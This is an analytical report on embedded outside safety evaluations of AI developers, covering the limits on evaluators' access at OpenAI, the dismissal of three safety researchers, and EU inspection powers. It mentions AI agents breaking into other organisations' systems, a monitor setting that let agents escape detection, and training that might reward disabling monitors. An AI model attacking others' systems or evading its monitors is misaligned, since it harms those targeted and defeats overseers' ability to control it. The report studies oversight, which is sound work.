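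The evaluators work on site, in an environment that OpenAI controls. Like company devices in other industries, this setup makes theft harder but lets OpenAI watch the evaluators' work. Transluce can bring some of its own software and tests, which should save it time because it makes a program for analysing AI agents' behaviour.

One of the tightest restrictions is on contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

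The list keeps evaluators away from people who know valuable secrets unrelated to the assessment. It also gives busy engineers some protection from constant questions. But an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem can't quietly tell Apollo, and such an employee may be the person Apollo most needs to hear from. European Central Bank inspectors, by contrast, can question bank staff of any rank without the bank's contact person in the room.

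Another clause bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it in conversation unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is correct. For example, an approved engineer might mention that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the fact, subject to redaction. If those records are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what she said.

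There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have confused two monitors, or she may not know that another was running in its place. A formal statement from the company is better evidence than a remark in a corridor, and a false one would embarrass the company much more. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but they might not know what it was.

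How much this rule burdens evaluators depends on the other rules. Evaluators who can open any log seldom need an attestation, because they can easily check most claims themselves, but those with narrow access need them often. Requesting an attestation can also expose the source of a claim. If only three approved employees work on the monitor, OpenAI won't have much trouble guessing which of them told Apollo about August, and engineers who realise this may say less.

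Transluce can study at least one internal-only model (one that OpenAI uses but hasn't released), but it can't publish any results about such models. This restriction is harder to defend, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping competitors from learning what its next model can do. Results from an unfinished model can also mislead, since later training may remove a fault or add a new one.

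Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, but only an embedded evaluator can test internal ones, so the ban on publishing results about internal models applies where the evaluator's access is most valuable. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Under a ban like this one, METR and Redwood Research could have published results only about the model that the other 5 per cent used, and their report would have been nearly useless.

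OpenAI let those investigators publish a great deal about the research model, so it evidently doesn't consider all such information too sensitive. Its 2025 contracts were a little more flexible in that a model stopped counting as non-public once OpenAI released it, so a tester could publish after the release. This wouldn't help with a research model that is never released, but a fixed time limit would. In Transluce's case the damage is fairly small, since Transluce can judge most of OpenAI's tests by trying them on released models.

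OpenAI also wants time to fix flaws before the public reads about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists such a period among the seven principles the company published in September, and the November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". The term comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Delaying publication is clearly right when the flaw is a setting that lets an agent avoid monitoring.

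Many findings would not help an attacker, such as a conclusion by Transluce that a test measures politeness instead of honesty. Delaying these findings would mainly give OpenAI time to say that it had already fixed the problem. Transluce's pilot should end around the middle of January. If OpenAI then had 90 days for repairs, a common period in software security, readers would get the report in mid-April at the earliest, and it might describe tests that OpenAI no longer used. A sensible rule would delay the details of a security flaw but let the evaluator publish everything else immediately.

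The protocols also include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Cooling-off periods can protect the evaluators' independence, OpenAI's secrets or both, depending on which jobs they cover.

A stricter version would also stop evaluators from assessing OpenAI's competitors. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would have to keep two separate teams. It would then lose some of the benefit of comparing companies, such as noticing that one has no defence against a fault the other fixed a year earlier.

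### What the evaluators got in return

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right. It can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

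This gives OpenAI a reason to approve requests, because each refusal may appear in a public report. But readers won't learn much from the number of refusals. OpenAI could approve 19 minor requests and decline the only one that mattered, so Transluce will need to explain what each refusal prevented it from finding out.

The right also works only if readers pay attention to what Apollo says it couldn't examine. If Apollo reported no sign of subversion in training but added that it couldn't examine internal use, a newspaper might print only the first half, and narrow access would then have helped OpenAI's reputation. If customers and regulators treated "we couldn't assess this" as bad news, OpenAI would be better off opening the records, at least when they contained nothing alarming.

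The strongest protection in Transluce's agreement is that the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, which presumably include results about internal-only models. OpenAI gives up very little secrecy this way, because the information stays with people who oversee the company. Committee members can also compare the full report with the public one and ask executives why they wanted a passage removed.

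In banking, too, the full inspection report goes to the supervisor and not to the public. But a bank's supervisor is a public authority, whereas this committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation. Even if the committee is independent of the managers whose work Transluce is judging, it may be reluctant to delay an important model. A court could also order OpenAI to hand over the full report, as happened to Capital One with its report on a data breach.

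### Measured against the published standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September set out what more than 100 people considered the minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI's pilots clearly meet one of them, since the company chose several organisations with different kinds of expertise. Transluce's terms come close to meeting two more. Transluce has editorial control, apart from the redactions and the ban on publishing internal-only results, and it can talk directly to an oversight committee.

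The pilots do worse on publication. The signatories accept redactions only if they go through a process with a time limit and protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety. Under that standard, OpenAI would have to identify which of these interests was at stake before removing the 150 contaminated test questions from Transluce's report, and it would probably struggle to find one. A complete ban on publishing results about internal-only models wouldn't be acceptable either.

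OpenAI's terms differ most from the letter's requests on how much access evaluators get. The signatories want evaluators to have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customer and other third-party data. They also ask for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which is hard to reconcile with a list of approved employees.

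Another gap is the lack of protection against retaliation. Transluce's published terms contain no promise about lawsuits. OpenAI can't withhold payment from an evaluator that takes no fee, but it could still decline to invite the evaluator back.

Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, his organisation accepted terms much weaker than those in the letter, which shows how little an open letter can achieve when the company can offer less. He need not have changed his mind, since an evaluator that refuses poor terms usually gets no access. Transluce may have decided that six weeks of limited access, with a right to criticise the limits, was better than waiting.

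The letter also mentions AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot in the final report. This should help readers compare these conditions with those of other evaluations that have used AEF-1, such as METR's spring report on four companies, but it doesn't mean that the pilot meets the standard.

Apollo Research published a framework with its own criteria at the end of September. Under it, evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and then report the results publicly. Apollo called the framework a minimal starting point and based much of it on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

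OpenAI accepted the basic design. Its pilot with Apollo uses almost exactly the four claims that Apollo proposed in October, which cover training, tests, internal use and the detection of subversive reasoning. This also fits OpenAI's own principles. Pires (2026), in *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA*, quotes the company's view that outside assessments should hold AI labs accountable through clear safety claims with independent support. Most of the disagreement is about what Apollo needs to see to assess the four claims.

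Two of the claims are very hard to prove because they cover everything that happened. To show that training didn't encourage subversion, Apollo would have to know about all of the training, but a single bad example would disprove the claim. Partial access is therefore much better for finding faults than for ruling them out.

Suppose a model was trained in 400 environments, one of which may have rewarded it for disabling a monitor. If Apollo can examine 40 of them, and the faulty one is equally likely to be any of the 400, it would have a 10 per cent chance of being among those Apollo can examine. Someone who began with a 50 per cent belief that such an environment existed should still put the chance at about 47 per cent after Apollo found nothing, even if Apollo would have recognised the fault immediately. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence if Apollo had access to more environments,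 but not if it had more time or better researchers.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. In its November announcement, OpenAI offered evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Three days before that announcement, Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

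Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed really allowed to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Slack is a difficult case because it may hold the only written explanation of why engineers ignored an alarm or chose a particular threshold, but its channels also contain private remarks about colleagues and secrets from unrelated projects. OpenAI could open only the channels that deal with monitoring, or let evaluators request every message about a particular incident. Either option would give evaluators substantial access, though less than an employee has.

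Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly.

In reply, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, wrote that the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to timely safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The company added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

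Raila's point about standards is only partly convincing. The industry hasn't agreed on any, but OpenAI had the September letter, Apollo's principles and AEF-1 to choose from. The AI Evaluator Forum cites METR's spring report, in which OpenAI took part, as an early use of AEF-1. But nobody knows how well any of these would work in practice, and a limited pilot is a normal way to find out.

Ahmad and the critics may both be right, because they are talking about different aspects of access. The access is deep in that it covers an unreleased checkpoint and the records of a major training run, which are among a developer's most sensitive assets and which many OpenAI employees probably can't open. But an employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague on another team, search old messages and look at a second system the same afternoon. An evaluator with a fixed scope has to request each of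 these steps, and OpenAI can refuse. Korbak sees the freedom to investigate as an employee can as the difference between an auditor and a contractor.

This kind of access would also have helped most with the faults outsiders have found so far. An evaluator who had to name the relevant system in advance might never have found the setting that made Anthropic's monitoring misclassify its agents.

The argument intensified in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

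Meinke's description sounds much narrower than OpenAI's list of models, training data and monitoring systems. The two are compatible if OpenAI is giving Apollo access to several kinds of records about a single stage of training. The scope could also grow later, since OpenAI wrote its list for the first of two phases of Apollo's work. But if the scope stays as narrow as Meinke describes, Apollo can't verify the claim about training as a whole, and it will be able to conclude even less about internal use.

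Apollo was able to complain partly because of the terms it negotiated. Under the 2025 contracts, the scope of its assignment would have been confidential, and the public might have seen only a favourable summary at the end. Apollo also took a risk by complaining, because it depends on OpenAI for the rest of the pilot and for any later invitation. Its willingness to speak up this early is a good sign that its reports will be independent.

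OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Apollo's assignment lasts four months, so OpenAI has time to widen it before then.

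## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI limited which employees Apollo could talk to, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety employees who had allegedly shared confidential information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, but it didn't explain how in its public statements that month.

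### The employees' accounts

The other two were Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. When the news broke, OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

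On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". Each also posted a short explanation on X.

Korbak wrote that he was called to a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety and told that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI gave him the reason about METR orally and without further details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood.

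Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes ensuring that people can still learn what a model intends from its written reasoning. The letter says that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the real reason was that the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

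Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. The letter says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

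The letter also responds to rumours. In September the news site The Information published an article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. The three deny they were its source and point out that the article undermined their work on monitorability. They also mention allegations about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

### OpenAI's reply

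OpenAI replied on X the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports. It said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter".

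That last phrase implies that the three left something out. If so, the letter doesn't reliably explain why they lost their jobs, but OpenAI didn't say what was missing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes only a general explanation, that the company can't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

OpenAI also agreed with parts of the letter. The three researchers had urged it to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, and it replied that it was finalising contracts with those evaluators. It accepted that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and praised the researchers' willingness to speak up.

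Two weeks later, the two sides' accounts still conflicted. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reported that the company cited violations of its information rules, while the researchers said the contact with outsiders was part of their jobs.

### How far the accounts conflict

OpenAI's and Korbak's statements could both be true. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Korbak says it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI might regard as a breach of its information rules rather than as raising concerns. But Balesni's claim about the company's motives contradicts OpenAI's denial, as does the broader allegation in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company used pretexts to punish the three researchers.

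OpenAI also calls its policies clear, while the letter says that those for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed. Here too both may be partly right, because a company can have a clear written rule against sharing confidential material and managers who ignore it for months because an urgent investigation needs the help. If managers then start enforcing the rule, whether it is fair to dismiss someone depends a lot on whether anyone had told them about the change.

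Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. This looks suspicious, but it doesn't tell us much about whether they broke information rules or annoyed their managers, because employees who deal with outsiders every day have more opportunities to do either. OpenAI's silence about the details isn't strong evidence either, since describing what somebody disclosed might disclose it again, and most employers avoid discussing individual dismissals in public.

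Wang wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". An obvious comparison is OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in spring 2024 for alleged leaking. The Information reported at the time that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Mowshowitz summarised Aschenbrenner's side in *OpenAI #8* (2024). Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about the company's poor cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a serious incident, and that OpenAI then looked for a reason to fire him. He also said the supposed leak contained nothing confidential.

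Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, but both are hard to settle in public. The best evidence about an alleged leak is usually confidential too, so the company can't easily publish it and the former employee can't easily rebut it publicly. The Safety and Security Committee could get around this by reading the investigation file, hearing from the three researchers and announcing whether it agreed with the dismissals. That wouldn't satisfy everyone, since the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it would be better than relying on the two sides' posts on X.

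The letter's claim about the effect on other staff is easier to believe than Balesni's claim about the company's motives. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and work as they used to. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell whether they are doing it too. Still, the letter's evidence is the impression of three people who had just lost their jobs. An anonymous staff survey would be more convincing.

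The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI didn't end that work, and it reached a new agreement with METR in November. The November pilots were narrower than what Altman had promised, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have offered more if the three had stayed.

### Why the most helpful employees run the most risk

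Whoever is right about these dismissals, joint evaluation puts employees in an awkward position. Evaluators work inside a company largely to ask its staff questions, and nearly every useful answer contains non-public information.

Suppose an evaluator asks why a monitor missed a group of agents, and the engineer replies that it reads only a fifth of their messages because the company needed the chips for a training run. The monitor's coverage is exactly what the evaluator came to find out. The reason for it reveals that the company is short of computing power, which a competitor would like to know, but it also explains why the monitoring is weak. Few people could decide mid-conversation how much of this they may say. A manager who reads the exchange two months later, after the company has become more nervous about leaks, may well disagree with the engineer's decision.

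If a later reviewer would object to one answer in 100 (an invented figure), an employee who gives ten answers has about a 10 per cent chance of having given at least one bad one, and an employee who gives 200 has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Even a careful contact person who answers many questions will therefore almost certainly break the rules eventually, while a colleague who avoids the evaluators will not. Since employees can lose their jobs for saying too much and seldom suffer for saying too little, it is sensible for a nervous employee to say very little.

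This also makes it hard to judge a company's motives. If nearly everyone who helps evaluators has broken a rule at some point, a company that wants to get rid of a critic can usually find a real violation, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish that company from one that objects to the violation itself.

Developers can't just drop the rules, though, because a well-meaning engineer might then hand evaluators a customer's files or the plans for an unreleased model. A right to redact reports is also less useful to a company that doesn't know what its staff have told the evaluators. Developers would probably respond by inviting fewer evaluators.

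### Rules that would let staff talk

The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The simplest way is a written list of what they may share. For a review of monitoring, the list might let any employee discuss alarm settings and missed incidents, require permission to share details of computing power, and forbid sharing customers' data or colleagues' personal affairs. Employees could then speak more freely about the permitted topics, and the list would protect their colleagues' privacy better than a vague appeal to discretion does.

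Investigations turn up things that a list's writers didn't expect, and if staff treat anything not on the list as forbidden, they may say less than they would without a list. Employees therefore also need someone who can answer questions about the list within hours, and a promise that they won't be punished for following that person's advice. If Korbak's account is accurate, a list like this might have prevented his dispute with OpenAI. It wouldn't have helped Wang, who needed the IT department to remove her access when she asked.

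A company can also choose which employees may talk to evaluators, as OpenAI later did for Apollo's pilot, so that it can train them and spare everyone else the worry. But Korbak was already an approved contact, so approving a person doesn't settle what that person may say. Approved contacts know that their managers chose them and can replace them. A short list makes it easy to guess who said what, and it shuts out employees with concerns who aren't on it. It would be better to let evaluators approach anyone by default and exclude only staff whose work is especially secret.

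Later disputes would be easier to settle if staff and evaluators exchanged messages only through a recorded system. The company could check what had leaked, and an employee accused of sharing too much could point to their exact words and the question that prompted them. A complete log of Korbak's messages to METR might show fairly quickly whether he had gone too far.

However, people are less candid when their manager can read what they write. An engineer might report a broken monitor in a logged channel but leave out that her manager had told her to ignore it. The log would also collect private remarks about colleagues, and a court could demand it. A company could reduce these problems by having someone outside management keep the log, open it only when there is a specific allegation, and delete old messages after a fixed period. Even so, some employees will discuss the important part only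 in person, where it isn't logged.

The last remedy is to protect people who report concerns. AI employees were asking for this well before the events of 2026. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

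Such protection probably encourages candour more than any other measure, especially if employees can speak to evaluators without their managers learning who they are. Confidential reporting protects the employee's privacy but disadvantages the people accused, who may not be able to answer a complaint properly if they can't know who made it.

But a rule that protects only whistleblowers could easily miss a case like Korbak's. He says he was answering METR's questions because that was his job, and he doesn't claim to have been blowing the whistle. A useful rule would have to cover honest answers to an evaluator as well as complaints.

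It would also need to deal with employers who give another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI already says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but that assurance didn't settle this dispute. A company could promise that before it dismisses anyone who has recently worked with evaluators, it will put its reasons in writing and let someone outside the employee's chain of command review them. It could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems during the review, so that a real leak didn't continue. Some employees who deserved to be dismissed would stay on the payroll for a few more weeks, but that seems a small drawback if it makes their colleagues less afraid to answer questions.

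## Government inspectors: legal powers, voluntary agreements and treaty proposals

OpenAI can decide what Apollo sees because Apollo has no legal right of access. Governments can give inspectors that right, and the European Union has done so. Since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to order developers to provide access to a model and fine those that refuse. But official inspections expose companies' secrets to a state. That worries developers even when the state is friendly, and some proposals for slowing down AI would bring in inspectors from a hostile one.

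### The European Union's power to inspect

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for the most advanced ones. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 92*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the Act, says the office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the office has requested don't settle the question. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm), especially after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and may request access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code".

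Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the European Commission can demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. Its access can include every level that the developer's own employees have. As written, this is the employee-like access that Altman promised in September, except that the developer can't narrow it later.

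The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a developer can't provide access that is too slow or limited to be useful. METR's investigators couldn't read OpenAI's records properly until the company raised their processing limit tenfold.

Another clause lets the Commission make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This helps protect secret test questions, though the Commission would have to trust the developer to do so. But if a thief stole an official's login while logging was off, the developer might never learn what the thief had taken. Outsiders have already used a contractor's login to reach Claude Mythos. A log that only a third party could open, and only after a suspected breach, would probably be safer for both sides.

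These powers cover models more than companies. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions interviewing engineers or reading their messages. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its safeguards before requesting access, but the developer would presumably choose who attends. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations to the office. An OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list could use it, although an evaluator working on site could ask more follow-up questions than a report form allows.

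The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million. As Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing access is itself an offence, so the Commission doesn't first have to prove that the model is dangerous. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, which matters because a company might prefer a fine to revealing a secret worth several billion. In urgent cases, it can do this before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

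### Secrets in the Commission's files

Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the authorities to protect any trade secrets they learn, including source code, and to request only data that is "strictly necessary". They must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. Under the Act's timetable, the article has applied since August 2025, a year before the start date for the Commission's powers to inspect and fine.

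Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a tiered system in which the most sensitive information goes to the narrowest audience. Authorities see more than the companies that build on a model, and the public gets a summary of the training data. In this system, a developer can cite trade secrecy to withhold information from the public, but less easily to withhold it from the regulator.

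A more critical analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice works against regulatory scrutiny. It recommends access on confidential but enforceable terms. The implementing regulation, which came a year later, partly provides this by specifying what the Commission can demand. However, a developer can still argue that a particular request isn't strictly necessary, and that dispute could outlast the model's useful life.

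Independent experts must keep the same secrets as officials and maintain their own security. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with that or any other developer in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but the requirement will raise questions about METR, Apollo and Transluce, which know the most about working inside AI companies. The developer can object to an expert and give reasons, but it has no veto, unlike OpenAI in its pilot with Transluce or a state that receives nuclear inspectors.

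Secrets could also reach a competitor's representatives. When the Commission moves to fine one developer, its file may contain documents from another. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file to defend the company, but they aren't allowed to share what they read with it. The regulation doesn't forbid them from later taking a job with that company or a competitor. If they do so within three years of the investigation, they have to inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

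The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. The duty to delete data conflicts somewhat with the need to keep evidence, since the Commission has five years, and sometimes longer, to fine a company for an offence. Over time, its files could become a better target for spies than those of any single evaluator.

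### Requests, but apparently no inspections yet

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats such requests as the foundation of the whole system, because the office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

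In October the office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

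The Commission doesn't seem to have gone beyond these requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories were still urging EU leaders in November to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about themselves. Article 92 may be the strongest legal right of access to a frontier model anywhere, but it has no track record.

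The AI Office's size could limit how often it inspects. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. If each works 44 weeks a year, they still have 1,584 person-weeks, enough for 56 assessments as large as the one METR did at Anthropic, or about 16 as large as Apollo's pilot. They have plenty of other work, but a quarter of their time would be enough to cover the handful of companies that matter most. Finding staff who can understand a frontier developer's code may be harder than making time for inspections.

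A bigger problem is that the Act may not cover the activities that most need inspecting. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers Constantin cites say this excludes internal testing from the Act. On their reading, the Commission would have a weak legal basis for inspecting the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission can reply that developers of the most advanced models must manage risks throughout a model's life, which, under the Commission's own guidelines, begins with the main training run. Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This argument seems fairly strong for a model that the developer later sells, but weaker for one that never leaves the laboratory. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide.

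### Audits that developers arrange themselves

A government can also require an inspection without sending its own staff. Developers may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers that searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often because the field is so small. Developers also choose the evaluator themselves, and one who only tests a model through an API could satisfy the Code.

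Under Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among the regulatory requirements for frontier AI, large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each year they must also hire a third party to audit their compliance with the rules on these frameworks.

Such an audit is more like checking a company's accounts than evaluating a model. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if the tests were poor. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. But a compliance auditor needs records that an outside tester never sees. Someone checking a promise to monitor all internal agents would have to look at the monitoring system, so Illinois could bring outsiders into companies that would never have invited METR. Annual audits are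 still infrequent for an industry that changes so fast.

### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements can restrict how a government obtains code. Otherwise, a country could demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling there, then pass it to local competitors. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement of 2020 forbids such demands, but lets regulators and courts require code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreement with Britain contains a similar ban, with exceptions that include courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect public safety online.

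An inspection after an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the North American exception well. A law requiring every foreign developer to host permanent inspectors before selling a model would fit much less well, because there would be no specific investigation. The exception also names regulators and courts, not private auditors, though a regulator could probably appoint an auditor to act for it. Weights may fall outside the ban because training produces them and no programmer writes them, though a developer's lawyers would no doubt dispute that.

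These commitments have already influenced AI law. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal papers that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained from the Commission. They show that its trade department made several requests about the draft AI Act, and that a digital trade agreement led to narrower access for authorities and external auditors. Under the final Act, national authorities can read the source code of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, only if they need it and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Article 92, which covers general-purpose models, doesn't make access to code a last resort.

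### Access by agreement

Government evaluators in Britain and the United States have mostly relied on developers' consent. In 2024 the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given CAISI and UK AISI models at several stages of development, prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, and internal documents about how the safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had given similar access to UK AISI, which was testing OpenAI's defences against biological misuse.

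This was far more access than customers get, and official testers can also bring classified knowledge that no nonprofit has. The access was to models and safeguards, however, and neither company described officials reading agents' logs or questioning staff, as embedded evaluators do. Either company could also have ended the arrangement without breaking a law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026, which OpenAI cited when it announced its November pilots, is also voluntary. Its wording supports embedded assessment but does not require it. A company could keep the accord's promise to partner with external auditors or evaluators by doing much less than OpenAI did, such as having an outside evaluator test its model remotely.

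In Europe, companies agreed to give the Commission access to their models shortly before it gained the power to compel them. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI opened a model to the Commission while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would make sure it got any access it needed. Virkkunen gave a similar warning, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan reports that the EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. The approaching deadline probably helped, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

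### What changes when a developer can't refuse

Legal powers most obviously help with companies that would never volunteer, but they can also help with those that do. The published assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI cover only what the companies agreed to show, and Anthropic was able to cancel METR's check of how it divided its computing power. An official acting under Article 92 could insist on access to the model, and the AI Office could separately demand documents about the computing power.

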